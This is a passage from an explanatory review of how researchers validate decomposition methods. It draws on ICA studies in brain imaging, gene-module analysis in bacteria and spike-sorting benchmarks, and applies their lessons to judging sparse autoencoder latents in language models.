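A researcher also has to decide how many of a cluster's members a new map must resemble to join it. Under *single linkage*, one is enough, so a cluster can include maps that look nothing alike. If map A resembles B and B resembles C, C joins the cluster even if it looks nothing like A. Under *complete linkage*, a new map must resemble every member, which prevents this but splits some real clusters.

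### How the test performed

Hyvärinen and Ramkumar first tried the method on simulated data from 12 people with 40 components each. Six of the people shared 20 components, and everything else was unrelated noise. They ran 250 trials with both error rates, the probability of at least one false cluster and the share of wrong members, set to 10%. The probability of a false cluster was around 10% in many cases, but it rose to 15% when the measurement noise had heavy tails, because the null distribution then slightly underestimates how similar unrelated maps can be. The share of wrong members was always clearly below 10%.

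They then used real fMRI scans of 10 people who had rested in the scanner for ten minutes.

| Components per person | Error rate | Linkage | Clusters | Average members | Share of components in a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 5% | Single | 25 | 6.9 | 36% |
| 48 | 5% | Complete | 36 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 48 | 1% | Complete | 34 | 3.9 | 28% |
| 25 | 5% | Complete | 18 | 4.2 | 30% |
| 75 | 5% | Complete | 93 | 3.9 | 49% |

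Some clusters corresponded to well-known brain networks. One covered the motor areas on both sides of the brain and included maps from six of the ten people. Another covered an auditory area and included maps from five.

About two thirds of the components matched nothing in most settings, but they weren't necessarily noise. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar point out that brains differ and that ICA may divide a network differently in each person. They cite earlier work on the default mode network, a set of regions whose activity usually falls when people do a task. ICA returned it as one component when the data had 10 dimensions but as up to four when the data had 50. With 48 components, ICA may split a network into two parts in one person and four in another, which would make the parts harder to match.

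### The same networks at rest and during tasks

Scans of ten people in one study share a scanner, a procedure and a task, which in this case was to rest. *Correspondence of the brain's functional architecture during activation and rest* (Smith, Fox and colleagues, 2009) compared two datasets with much less in common.

The first dataset was six minutes of resting fMRI from each of 36 adults. The second came from BrainMap, a database of published studies in which people performed tasks. BrainMap stores the coordinates where activity peaked, not the scans themselves. Smith and colleagues put a blurred spot at each peak, which produced 7,342 artificial images representing 29,671 people. They ran ICA separately on the two datasets, extracting 20 components from each.

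Ten components from one set clearly matched ten from the other, including networks for vision, hearing and movement and the default mode network. The correlations between paired maps ranged from 0.25 to 0.79 and averaged 0.53. Even the weakest was significant at p < 10⁻⁵ after correction for the number of possible pairings and the smoothness of the maps.

Repeating the analysis with 70 components divided the larger networks in similar ways in both datasets. The movement network, for instance, split into left and right halves, each including part of the cerebellum on the opposite side, which matches the brain's known wiring. The same detailed split is very unlikely to appear in both datasets by chance.

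A person's head movements during a resting scan can't have affected a list of peaks that other researchers published. But the two datasets still share some possible causes of error, because both depend largely on blood flow and Smith and colleagues used the same software and the same kind of ICA on each.

"Correspondence of the Brain's Functional Architecture During Activation and Rest" concludes that the brain's "full repertoire" of task networks is continuously active at rest. That is broader than the pairing supports, because about a third of the components that weren't artifacts had no clear partner. Most of these covered similar regions in the task and rest data, but the components from one dataset were mixtures of those from the other. In those cases, the evidence supports a shared space but not shared components, as when ICA runs find the same plane with different axes.

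### Gene modules from five sets of experiments

Gene expression is another example. A bacterium controls its genes largely through *transcription factors*, proteins that bind to DNA and turn particular genes up or down. The genes that one transcription factor controls are its *regulon*. *Escherichia coli* has thousands of genes, but most of its regulons are small and don't overlap much. According to *The iModulon framework*, about 67% of the genes with a known transcription factor have only one or two. Different groups of genes therefore vary fairly independently, which suits ICA.

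Researchers measure the expression of every gene under many conditions and run ICA on the resulting table. Each component gives every gene a weight, usually near zero, and has an activity level in each condition. The genes with large weights in a component form an *iModulon*, a group whose expression rises and falls together in fixed proportions. *The Escherichia coli transcriptome mostly consists of independently regulated modules* introduced the term and reported 92 iModulons, which explained 68% of the variation in expression.

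Sastry, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Independent component analysis recovers consistent regulatory signals from disparate datasets*, looked for the same modules in five *E. coli* datasets from different laboratories or technologies. Two used RNA sequencing and three used microarrays, an older method that measures expression with fixed probes. Sastry and colleagues ran ICA 100 times on each dataset and kept only components that appeared consistently across runs, so every module had already passed a stability test.

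They linked two modules if each was the other's best match by the correlation of their gene weights, and if that correlation was at least 0.3. This is a low threshold compared with the 0.7 common for SAEs, but each module has weights for 3,880 genes. If the genes varied independently, the best of 100 random correlations would be only about 0.04. (Genes that vary together make the true chance level higher.)

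Of the 336 modules, 151 (45%) had a match in at least one other dataset. Of these, 110 were *regulatory*, meaning their genes overlapped strongly with a known regulon. Five modules appeared in all five datasets. One of them contains targets of CysB, a regulator of sulfur use, and its five versions shared 87% of their genes on average.

The CysB module from the smallest dataset, with 56 samples, was the least similar. It contained many extra genes, and a combination of ten modules from the largest dataset accounted for 47% of the variation in its weights. With so few samples, ICA probably couldn't separate several regulators that changed together. One-to-one matching misses relationships like this, just as it can miss an SAE latent that a larger dictionary has split.

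A module's absence from other datasets is weak evidence that it isn't genuine. Some modules reflected changes to the bacteria's DNA, such as a gene that researchers had deleted in one strain. These modules have a known physical cause, but another dataset can contain the same module only if it includes a strain with the same change. Only one of them had a match in another dataset.

Sastry and colleagues also combined the five datasets and ran ICA on all 802 samples. Three quarters of the 181 resulting modules matched a module from at least one of the separate datasets. Nearly all the modules from the separate datasets that did not reappear either reflected DNA changes or had no known explanation. Another 44 modules were new, and 21 of these corresponded to regulators that ICA had not distinguished in any single dataset.

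### Artifacts recur too

Recurrence can't distinguish a real source from an artifact that has the same cause in every dataset. For example, each blink produces a large electrical signal that EEG electrodes pick up, most strongly near the eyes. Everyone blinks, so ICA can find a blink component with a similar pattern in one person after another, and that component would easily pass the test for consistency between people. Passing correctly supports the claim that the component is a blink, but it would also give strong support to the false claim that the component reflects activity in the frontal cortex.

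Head movement causes the same problem in fMRI because it changes the signal at the edges of the brain in every scan. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar acknowledge that artifacts sometimes form consistent clusters and that their test does not favour brain activity over them. In Smith and colleagues' analysis with 70 components, about 25 of the resting components and about 10 of the BrainMap components were artifacts.

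In gene expression, the equivalent is a *batch effect*, a difference between samples caused by how or where a laboratory processed them. When Sastry and colleagues combined their datasets without correcting for this, the largest differences between samples reflected which dataset they came from. In the ICA results, these differences affected the modules' activity levels much more than their gene weights. Researchers can therefore compare which genes belong to a module across laboratories, but not its activity levels.

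A batch effect recurs across datasets that share its cause. Two of Sastry and colleagues' microarray datasets used the same model of array, so a module that appeared only in those two might reflect a quirk of the array's probes. RNA sequencing doesn't use those probes, so they couldn't explain a module that also appeared in the RNA sequencing data. Some modules are technical even when all the data come from one technology. *The transcriptional regulatory network of the Escherichia coli MG1655 reference strain* reports 115 modules from RNA sequencing, 77 of them regulatory, and has a separate "Technical" category.

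It is therefore best to choose new data that lack the cause of the suspected artifact. More scans from the same scanner wouldn't help rule out a scanner fault, however many people were scanned.

### What "other data" means for a language model

A language model's activations contain no measurement noise. With the same weights and the same text, the numbers are the same apart from small rounding differences. The accidents come from which text the researchers happened to use and from the random numbers that started the model's own training. There are several ways to vary these:

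- **New text for the dictionary.** Researchers can train another SAE on the same model with different text, to check that a latent doesn't depend on particular passages.
- **A retrained model.** They can train the language model again from new random weights on the same text. This is the closest equivalent to scanning a second person.
- **Another architecture.** They can look for the latent in a model with a different design, usually from another developer.
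- **Another language.** They can check whether a component found in English has a counterpart in Japanese.

Which data to use depends on the claim. If a researcher claims that one model's later layers read a French direction, only new text run through that model tests the claim directly, because another model may handle French differently without making the claim false. If the researcher claims that language models in general learn to represent French, they have to look at other models.

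Two SAEs trained on the same model have decoder vectors in the same space, so researchers can compare their latents by the cosine between those vectors. This doesn't work across models, because entries at the same position in their activation vectors don't correspond and the vectors may differ in length. Researchers instead give both models the same text and correlate the latents' activations.

### New text for the same model

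An SAE learns only from its training text, so one trained on children's stories is unlikely to have a latent for Supreme Court citations, even if the language model represents them. A mismatch between SAEs trained on different kinds of text therefore isn't evidence that either is wrong.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that the latents of two SAEs trained on different samples match increasingly well as the data grow, if three conditions hold. The samples must represent the same population of activations, so that both SAEs have the same ideal solution. That solution must be unique, and training must come close to it. Text from two different sources fails the first condition.

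Their experiments kept the data source fixed and varied the amount of data. They trained SAEs on randomly selected activations and compared each SAE with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. A *counterpart* is a latent that pairs with the same reference latent whether matched by encoder or decoder weights. A *shared* latent is a counterpart whose cosine similarity with that reference latent is at least 0.7 for both sets of weights.

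| Training tokens | Latents with a counterpart | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference with 5 million tokens, so here too it settled long before the latents did.

The high counterpart rates may be misleading. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of latents matched with those in another SAE, along with their index numbers. In two of the three, the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). The order of latents is arbitrary, so this would be very unlikely unless the two SAEs started from the same random weights. Latent 2782 responded to the word "average" in the small SAE but to mathematical formatting in the reference SAE, so the two probably matched because of their shared starting weights. Shared starting weights would also inflate the number of shared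 latents, so 29% looks like a high estimate.

Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation only once. Both can't be true if the batch size stayed the same, so part of the effect may come from shorter training rather than less data.

In a second version, Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were as far apart as possible. The selected vectors were 29% longer on average at the smallest budget. SAEs trained on them reconstructed activations less well than SAEs trained on random samples, but automatic descriptions predicted the latents of the first group better in 79% of comparisons.

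### The same components in three languages

An early attempt to apply the brain-imaging tests to language used word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, took 300-dimensional embeddings of 50,000 words each in English, Japanese and Chinese. They used a dictionary to match 6,903 words across the three vocabularies.

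They ran Icasso with ten restarts per language and found 118 clusters with a quality index above 0.8 for English, 64 for Japanese and 104 for Chinese. They then took the 118 best components from each language and applied Hyvärinen and Ramkumar's test, treating the languages as three people and setting both error rates to 1%.

The test grouped 120 of the 354 components into 47 clusters. Of these clusters, 26 included all three languages and 21 included two. In one cluster, the top English words were "boat", "sail" and "buoy", the top Japanese words meant "fishing industry", "fisherman" and "whaling", and the Chinese words were similar. Other clusters concerned war, religion, film and mathematics.

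The comparison used 118 components from every language, so it included 54 Japanese components with a stability index of 0.8 or lower. Some of these may have failed to match because they were unstable. The overall match rate of about a third therefore probably underestimates the share of stable components that recur.

Five people who knew all three languages judged whether the matched components had similar meanings. Li and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.364 and take this as fair agreement between the components and human judgment. However, kappa measures how much the judges agreed with each other, not how often they accepted a match. The agreement expected by chance, 0.531, implies that they judged either about 62% or about 38% of the matches to be similar, but the reported figures don't show which.

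### One dictionary for four models

Researchers usually compare modern language models by training an SAE for each and then matching the latents. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports that this finds partners for only a minority of latents. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, Michael Lan and colleagues argued in 2024 that the spaces these latents span are still similar across models.

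To interpret a low matching rate between SAEs trained on different models, a researcher also needs the rate between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, because those disagree too. If SAEs from one model share 42% of their latents and SAEs from two models share 35%, the models may represent nearly the same things.

Ognev and colleagues avoid matching by training one dictionary for several models at once. They used base versions of Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3, each with roughly a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent, such as number 500, is supposed to mean the same thing in all four.

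The models divide text into tokens differently, so the method first finds stretches of text that end at the same point for all of them. Each encoder then scores the latents. Half the time, the method scales the four sets of scores so that no model dominates, adds them up, and activates the top latents for every model. The rest of the time, it selects the latents using only the scores from one randomly chosen model. Each decoder is trained to rebuild its own model's activations, both from that model's latents and from the other models' latents.

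The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. When each model selected its own latents, the median correlation between two models' activations of the same latent was about 0.79. This is 1.8 times the correlation for separate SAEs matched afterwards, which was therefore roughly 0.44.

The lower figure is the better measure of recurrence because the separate SAEs were not trained to agree. The shared dictionary was trained to make the models select the same latents at similar strengths, and Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that this optimises two of their three measures of agreement. The training did not target the third measure, whether the latents mean the same thing. When a latent had a clear description in one model, that description also worked fairly well in the others. But when each latent was given a single description shared across the models, only 17%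 had a clear description.

In a stricter test, they trained a dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and then trained only an encoder and a decoder for the fourth. They held out each of the four models in turn, and the held-out model could use the existing latents every time. On average, reconstruction reached 98% of what a dedicated SAE achieved, and the correlation with the other models was again about 0.79. The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, whose design differs substantially from that of the original four.

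This is better evidence than the joint training because the new model did not influence what the latents were. But its encoder still learned to activate the latents that the other models had selected, so training produced part of the agreement. A useful control would be to attach a model with random weights to the same frozen dictionary. If that also produced high correlations, the result would be weak evidence of what the models had learned.

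### Whether shared text explains the agreement

Language models train on overlapping collections of web text, and researchers compare them by giving them the same passages. This shared text could therefore produce the same component in every model, as blinking does in EEG recordings from different people.

This is a serious problem for latents that respond to single words. Even an untrained transformer gives "Paris" its own vector. SAEs trained on two such networks could each have a latent for "Paris", and the two latents would be active on the same tokens. Their correlation would be close to 1 although neither network had learned anything.

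Ognev and colleagues trained their dictionary on educational web pages and then tested it on Wikipedia. Agreement between the models was essentially unchanged, so the result probably doesn't depend on the particular pages used to train the dictionary. The test doesn't address the overlap in the models' own training data, and the latents for single words would also transfer to Wikipedia.

A second experiment addresses the objection more directly. Ognev and colleagues took 13 kinds of concept that earlier research had reported in language models and wrote eight pairs of texts for each that differed in the concept. They kept a latent only if it distinguished the paired texts in all four models and its strongest activations on other text confirmed the concept. Most candidates failed, often because the latent responded to a related topic instead. One of the six examples they present is a latent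 for evaluative language that responded in two languages. The two languages use different words, so recognising words can't explain the latent's responses.

Untrained networks are again the natural baseline. Researchers could run the whole procedure, from SAE training to matching, on two networks with random weights, using the same text. Latents would count as evidence that training produces the same features only if they matched better between the trained models than between the random ones.

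This baseline matters only for claims about what models learn. If the claim is just that a latent tracks praise in the text, two models agreeing because the text contains praise is evidence for it. Agreement also doesn't show that the models use the latent in the same way. Ognev and colleagues compared measures of what the shared latents respond to and how they affect the output, and found only moderate correlations between models, of about 0.5.

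The strictest test would compare models on translated sentences after training them on texts with as little as possible in common, such as one model only on English and another only on Japanese. Li and colleagues' word embeddings come close to this, though texts in different languages still share topics such as war and fishing. The team also tried ICA on BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, but ICA did not converge. They attribute this mainly to a shortage of text translated into all three languages.

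## Does a separate measurement confirm it?

A blink component passes a recurrence test whether the researcher calls it a blink or activity in the frontal cortex. To decide which it is, the researcher needs evidence from outside the EEG, such as a camera pointed at the eyes.

A measurement is *independent* of a decomposition if whatever makes the decomposition wrong doesn't make the measurement wrong in the same way. The measurement doesn't have to be more accurate than the decomposition. A camera filming the eyes may miss some blinks, but loose electrodes and badly chosen ICA settings don't affect it, so close agreement between the camera and an ICA component of the EEG would be hard to explain unless the component really is a blink. Running a second ICA algorithm on the same EEG wouldn't be an independent check, because any faults in the recording would affect both algorithms.

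### A second electrode on one neuron

Spike sorting has the clearest example. In a *paired recording*, one probe sits among many neurons and picks up a mixture of their spikes, while a second electrode sits inside one of those neurons or against its membrane. The second electrode picks up that neuron so strongly that researchers can read off its firing times without sorting. They then run a sorting program on only the first probe's data and check whether any of its *units* (the program's candidate neurons) fired at the same times.

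The two electrodes can still share some errors, since the animal's movements may disturb both. In one group of recordings, researchers removed the stretches with movement artifacts before making the comparison.

Magland, Jun and colleagues (2020), in *SpikeForest, reproducible web-facing ground-truth validation of automated neural spike sorters*, describe a public benchmark for this comparison. A true spike counts as matched if the unit has a spike within one millisecond of it. True spikes without a match are missed, and the unit's remaining spikes are false. Three scores follow:

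precision = matched / (matched + false)
recall = matched / (matched + missed)
accuracy = matched / (matched + missed + false)

Suppose the second electrode shows that a neuron fired 600 times in ten minutes. Program A returns a unit with 700 spikes, 560 of which match, and program B returns a unit with 300 spikes, 290 of which match.

| | Matched | Missed | False | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
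|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 560 | 40 | 140 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Program B | 290 | 310 | 10 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Program A has probably mixed in spikes from a neighbouring neuron, and program B may have split the neuron into two units. Magland and colleagues explain that mixing can make two neurons seem to interact when they don't, and splitting makes a neuron seem less active than it is.

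Chance matches hardly affect these scores. A unit with 700 spikes at random times would match only one or two of the 600 true spikes, for an accuracy of about 0.001. Even the best of several hundred random units would score close to zero.

The accuracy formula is the same as the agreement score for two sorting programs in the section on reruns. Here, one of the two lists is known to be right, so a low score counts against the program that made the other list, whereas a low agreement score could be due to errors by either program.

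### What SpikeForest found

The benchmark ran ten sorting programs on 650 recordings from eleven laboratories. For each neuron with known firing times, it reported the scores of the most accurate unit. No program was best everywhere, but four (IronClust, KiloSort2, MountainSort4 and SpyKING CIRCUS) were each among the most accurate in at least six of the 13 groups of recordings.

The recordings contain about 35,000 neurons with known firing times, but only 174 come from paired recordings, with one neuron each. Nearly all the others are simulated. Paired recordings are slow to make, and rankings of sorting programs based on only a few of them are unstable. In one group of 15 neurons, only 11 had spikes strong enough for any program to sort. Wrongly splitting or merging one neuron could change a program's average accuracy on that group by 0.05, enough to decide which program ranked first.

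On the paired recordings, most programs had much lower precision than recall, so their output included many false spikes. On the simulations, precision was often higher than recall. Magland and colleagues concluded that the simulations may not yet reproduce the firing and noise of real tissue, even though some model the shapes and connections of individual neurons in detail. They needed the paired recordings to discover this.

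A paired recording also tests only one unit. If a program returns 100 units and one matches the neuron recorded by the second electrode, the other 99 remain unconfirmed. SpikeForest didn't penalise programs for returning false units, and in the simulations, where every neuron is known, KiloSort2 returned the most false ones.

Researchers can still use known firing times to help with the unconfirmed units, by finding out which easier checks predict accuracy. Magland and colleagues tried three on simulated data from four-channel probes: how far a unit's spikes stand out from the noise, how often it fires, and how often its spikes come closer together than a single neuron could fire. For IronClust, the first and third predicted accuracy well. For KiloSort2 and MountainSort4, only the firing rate did. A check that works for one program's units may therefore be of little use for another's.

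### Scalp maps that fit a single dipole

Researchers can't easily put a second electrode on an EEG source, so they check whether a component matches what physics predicts for a real source. Each component has a scalp map, which is its column of the mixing matrix and shows how strongly it appears at each electrode. A small patch of cortex whose cells are active together should produce nearly the same map as a *current dipole*, a tiny source with one position and one direction. A fitting program searches for the position and direction that best reproduce the component's map, and reports how much of the map's variance the dipole doesn't explain.

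In *Independent EEG Sources Are Dipolar* (2012), Delorme, Palmer and colleagues applied this test to 22 algorithms. They used 71-channel EEG from 13 people doing a memory task, with about 300,000 time points per person. They called a component near-dipolar if the best-fitting dipole left less than 10% of the variance unexplained.

| Algorithm | Near-dipolar components |
|---|---|
| AMICA | 48.6% |
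| Extended Infomax | 43.8% |
| FastICA | 35.5% |
| SOBI | 24.5% |
| Principal component analysis | 4.4% |
| Sphering | 87.0% |

The algorithms in the table use only the electrodes' signals, not their positions, so nothing in their design favours dipole-like maps. Among 18 of the algorithms, those that made the components' time courses more independent also returned more dipole-like maps. The relationship was nearly linear, and independence accounted for 96% of the variation between algorithms at the 5% cutoff. This is good evidence that ICA as a method tends to find physically plausible sources.

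The dipole test is much weaker evidence about any one component. Sphering, for example, is a form of whitening that keeps each component centred on one electrode. Its maps almost always resemble that of a dipole directly below the electrode and pointing outwards, because such a dipole also produces a smooth bump on the scalp. Sphering therefore does better on the dipole test than every other method in the study by a wide margin, but Delorme and colleagues point out that its dipoles don't indicate where the real sources are.

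A component can also pass the single-dipole test for the wrong reason, or fail it although it is real. A scalp muscle or a single noisy electrode can produce a map that looks like a dipole's. A blink fits two dipoles better than one because it involves both eyes, and two strongly connected patches of cortex might act as a single source. Delorme and colleagues say that even a very close fit doesn't rule out other kinds of source, and that no ground truth about EEG sources was available.

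The percentages also depend on who was in the study, and a random group of people might give quite different ones. The team chose 14 of 23 people based on their ICA results, half because they had many dipole-like maps and half because they had few, and later dropped one.

According to *Neurophysiologic Characterization of Resting State Connectivity Abnormalities in Schizophrenia Patients*, researchers often take findings like these as evidence that ICA is physiologically valid. Others use dipole fit to filter components. *Identification of selection and inhibition components in a Go/NoGo task* describes discarding every component whose best dipole left more than 15% of the variance unexplained. This is a reasonable way to remove implausible components, but researchers who do it can't cite the good fit of the remaining components as evidence for them, because the filter kept only components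 that fit well.

### Where regulator proteins bind

Gene modules can be tested more directly. ICA finds them from expression levels alone, and if a module reflects one transcription factor, that protein should bind to the DNA near the module's genes. Binding experiments don't use expression levels, so they don't share the errors in the expression data.

*The Escherichia coli transcriptome mostly consists of independently regulated modules* first compared its 92 modules with a database of more than 7,000 known regulatory interactions and linked 61 of them to regulators. Another 15 reflected genetic changes in the strains, 10 had a shared biological function but no identified regulator, and 6 had no explanation.

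Precision and recall work here as they do in spike sorting. Precision is the share of a module's genes that are known targets of its regulator, and it averaged 78% across the 61 modules. Recall is the share of the known targets that appear in the module. The module for MetJ, which controls production of the amino acid methionine, had 17 genes, and 11 were known targets. Only about one in 15 random sets of 17 genes would contain even one known MetJ target.

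The other six genes could have been mistakes by ICA or gaps in the database. To find out, the researchers used ChIP-exo, a method that locates where a chosen protein binds to DNA. They found MetJ binding sites next to all 17 genes. They repeated the experiment for CysB, which regulates sulfur use, and found binding sites next to all but one of the genes in the two modules linked to it. The database also listed 11 targets of MetJ or CysB that ICA had left out, and the experiments detected no binding near 9 of them.

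In these two cases, ICA matched the new measurement better than the database did. This strongly supports the three modules and suggests that the 78% average may understate how many of the modules' genes are real targets. But two experiments can't establish the same for the other 58 modules.

Binding is evidence that a module's genes are targets of the regulator, but not that the module contains all of the regulator's targets. The module for Fnr, which controls the response to a lack of oxygen, had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.08. A protein can also bind near a gene without changing its expression, and deleting the regulator directly tests whether it affects expression.

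The link between modules and regulators holds in more than one bacterium. In *Machine learning uncovers independently regulated modules in the Bacillus subtilis transcriptome*, 63 of 83 modules matched a known regulator. *The transcriptional regulatory network of the Escherichia coli MG1655 reference strain* reports that 67% of modules had a regulator in a later *E. coli* dataset of 584 samples, almost the same as the 66% found with 278 samples.

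### No second instrument for a feature

Researchers have no record of which features were present on a given word that was made without interpreting the numbers inside the language model. They can already read those numbers exactly, so a second way of reading them would add nothing. For a neuron, an electrode touching the membrane can record when the cell fires without any spike sorting. Nobody knows of an equivalent measurement for a feature.

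This matters less if the claim is about the text. Suppose the claim is that a latent tracks French. The language of a document is usually known from its source, without using the model or the SAE, so it provides an independent measurement, much like a rat's location when it is compared with components from the rat's hippocampus. If 500 of 10,000 passages are French and the latent is active on 520 passages, of which 480 are French, its precision is 0.92 and its recall is 0.96. The only other thing the researcher needs to account for is how many latents they searched to find this one.

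The same scores don't show that the model has a French feature or that its later layers use one. For claims about the model itself, researchers rely on substitutes for a separate measurement.

### Human labels and automatic explanations

The most common substitute for a separate measurement is to have a person or a language model describe the passages on which a latent is most active. Automatic scoring then measures how well the description predicts the latent's activity on other passages.

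Both the description and the correct answers for the predictions come from the latent's own activations. If the latent is an artifact of SAE training, a description of it can still predict its activity very well. For example, b₁ = (2,1,0) in the rival dictionary mixed two original directions. If a₁ stood for rivers and a₂ for bridges, a latent for b₁ would be most active on passages about both. "Rivers with bridges" would be an accurate description, although the data came from two separate features. A high score shows that a latent's activity follows a pattern that can be described in words.

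The experiments reported earlier support this. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, SAEs with parts frozen at random values got almost the same interpretability score as ordinary ones, and latents from untrained transformers also scored well. So a good explanation score is little evidence that a latent is one of the model's features. A poor score isn't strong evidence against it either, because the model may use properties that have no short description.

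Human judgment has a similar problem. Nelson and colleagues say that most work on understanding neural networks judges identifiability subjectively, by whether components match concepts people recognise. Spike sorting offers some evidence about how well expert judgment can replace a second electrode. SpikeForest includes one set of recordings that people sorted by hand three separate times, and Magland and colleagues stress that it has no ground truth. Klusta, a program substantially less accurate than the others on most of the data, found the most units with an accuracy above 0.8 when scored against this hand sorting. The recordings came from a different laboratory and probe, which could explain part of this, but experts may also share some of a program's mistakes because they look at the same electrode data.

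A human label is independent when the person making it can't see the latent's activity. For example, annotators can mark which passages contain sarcasm before anyone compares their marks with the latent. Agreement then supports the claim that the latent tracks sarcasm in the text, as with French.

### Planted features

Researchers can also create artificial activations from features they choose, then check whether an SAE recovers them. Because they know every true feature, they can identify the ones the SAE misses.

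Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as features. Each data point was a sum of about 20 of them, with varying strengths. In one version, every feature was equally common. In the other, frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million data points to 6 in a hundred, which is closer to the uneven frequencies seen in real SAEs. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents, with 20 active per input, to match the true numbers, and found the latent closest to each feature. A cosine of 0.8 with that latent is a demanding standard, since the closest of 3,200 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.35.

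When the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design with nested dictionaries) also found almost none. When the frequencies were uneven, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

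Much of the gap between reconstruction and recovery arises because some features are active much more often than others. With the range of frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore miss most features and lose little activity. For real SAEs, high explained variance is very weak evidence that rare features have been recovered.

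The setting may be harsher than a real model. If 20 of 3,200 features are active with strength 1 in 100 dimensions, about 40 of the inactive features will line up with the data point as well as an active one typically does, because random directions overlap slightly. The same calculation for Gemma-2-2B, with 160 of 73,728 features active in 2,304 dimensions, gives only about 5, though the true figure may be higher because real features probably crowd into fewer dimensions. The planted SAEs also explained only 71% of the variance in their data, compared with about 85% for the team's Gemma SAEs, so their failure doesn't prove that an SAE that explained 85% would fail too.

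Choi and colleagues tested 16 settings of varying difficulty. They planted between 3,072 and 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at once, and tried four degrees of unevenness in the feature frequencies. The table shows results for equal frequencies. The first two columns give the average cosine between matched latents and true features. The last two give the correlation between latent and true activations, first using the SAE's encoder and then after solving for the best sparse code with the dictionary held fixed.

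| Planted features | ReLU directions | TopK directions | TopK activations | TopK activations, re-solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With 12,288 features, TopK's directions were little better than random directions, whose closest match would have a cosine similarity of about 0.14. With 3,072 features, its directions were nearly perfect, but its activations weren't. An SAE can therefore learn the right direction for a feature without accurately detecting when the feature is present.

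Uneven frequencies made recovery worse again. Choi and colleagues' own method, which solves for the sparse code of every data point during training, recovered both directions and activations almost perfectly in all 16 settings.

The two studies disagree about TopK. It recovered nearly everything in Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency data but failed on Choi and colleagues' larger equal-frequency dictionaries, where features interfere with each other less. Choi and colleagues trained on a million data points, five times over, to reduce the chance that too little data caused the failures. But a real SAE may be trained on 500 million tokens, so undertraining could still be responsible. Neither study shows which design would best recover a real model's features, since a change in the training setup might reverse the ranking.

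### Networks whose variables researchers know

Planting features produces artificial activations. Another approach uses a real network that has to work with quantities researchers can calculate themselves.

A network trained to predict the next move in a board game allows a separate measurement, because the previous moves determine where every piece stands. Researchers can compute the board from those moves, without using the network's activations or the SAE, and check whether an SAE latent is active exactly when, say, a black piece occupies a certain square. But the network may not represent the board one square at a time, so a latent that matches no square isn't necessarily wrong.

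A *compiled transformer* removes that uncertainty. A compiler translates a human-written program into the network's weights, without any training. Researchers know which variables the network computes and which directions hold them, so they can score an SAE as precisely as with planted features. The drawback is that training may produce much messier representations than a compiler does.

Networks that solve physics equations fall in between. *PhysSAE* applied SAEs to small networks that take a position and a time and output an equation's solution at that point. It trained three networks for each of six equations and three SAEs for each network, then correlated the latents' activity with physical quantities such as the size of the wave and how steeply it changes.

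They computed these quantities from exact formulas or separate numerical solutions, which made the measurement independent of the network's output. The output is a weighted sum of the same activations that the SAE decomposes, so the latents would have correlated with it even if the network had learned no physics.

The best correlation for each equation, averaged over the three networks, ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. In the network for the Schrödinger equation, one latent followed the path of a moving wave with a correlation of 0.83. All the results were far above a null computed by shuffling the quantities across the grid. But this null is too easy to beat, because shuffling destroys smoothness, and two unrelated smooth quantities correlate much more than two shuffled ones. SAEs trained on the activations of an untrained network would give a better null, because those activations also vary smoothly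 with x and t.

The highest single correlation, 0.951, came from an equation that the network had failed to solve, with an error of about 95%. A latent tracked the quantity x − 30t, which stays constant along the path of the wave, and the researchers concluded that the network had learned this basic property despite its poor solution. But a latent could score highly without the network having learned anything about the wave, because time is one of the network's two inputs and x − 30t is nearly a multiple of t unless x covers a far wider range than t. If x runs from −1 to 1 and t from 0 to 1, the correlation between x − 30t and t is −0.998.

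SAEs trained with different seeds also rarely recovered the same latents. The average cosine between matched latents was about 0.35, compared with about 0.26 for the best match among random directions, and only 1–2% of pairs exceeded 0.7. The SAEs may have had too many active latents for a unique solution. They used between 77 and 141 at once in a 128-dimensional space, where Hillar and Sommer's spark condition can't hold with more than 64.

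A latent can therefore correlate strongly with a known quantity without being the only direction that does. The correlation is evidence that this latent tracks the wave, but not that the network has a single wave feature that the SAE has found.

### What success on planted features supports

Researchers usually build artificial activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, which is the structure SAEs assume. A method that recovers the planted features would therefore find a real model's features if the model's activations had this structure, but the test doesn't show whether they do. For example, a real model might store compass bearings on a circle, and an SAE that recovers every planted direction in the artificial data would still cut that circle into arbitrary pieces.

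Failure on planted features is more informative than success, as long as the test isn't much harder than the real problem. If a method can't find features in data that fits its own assumptions, there is little reason to expect it to find them elsewhere. Korznikov and colleagues' results are therefore a serious warning about rare features, whose frequencies in the artificial data resemble real ones, and a weaker warning about SAEs in general.

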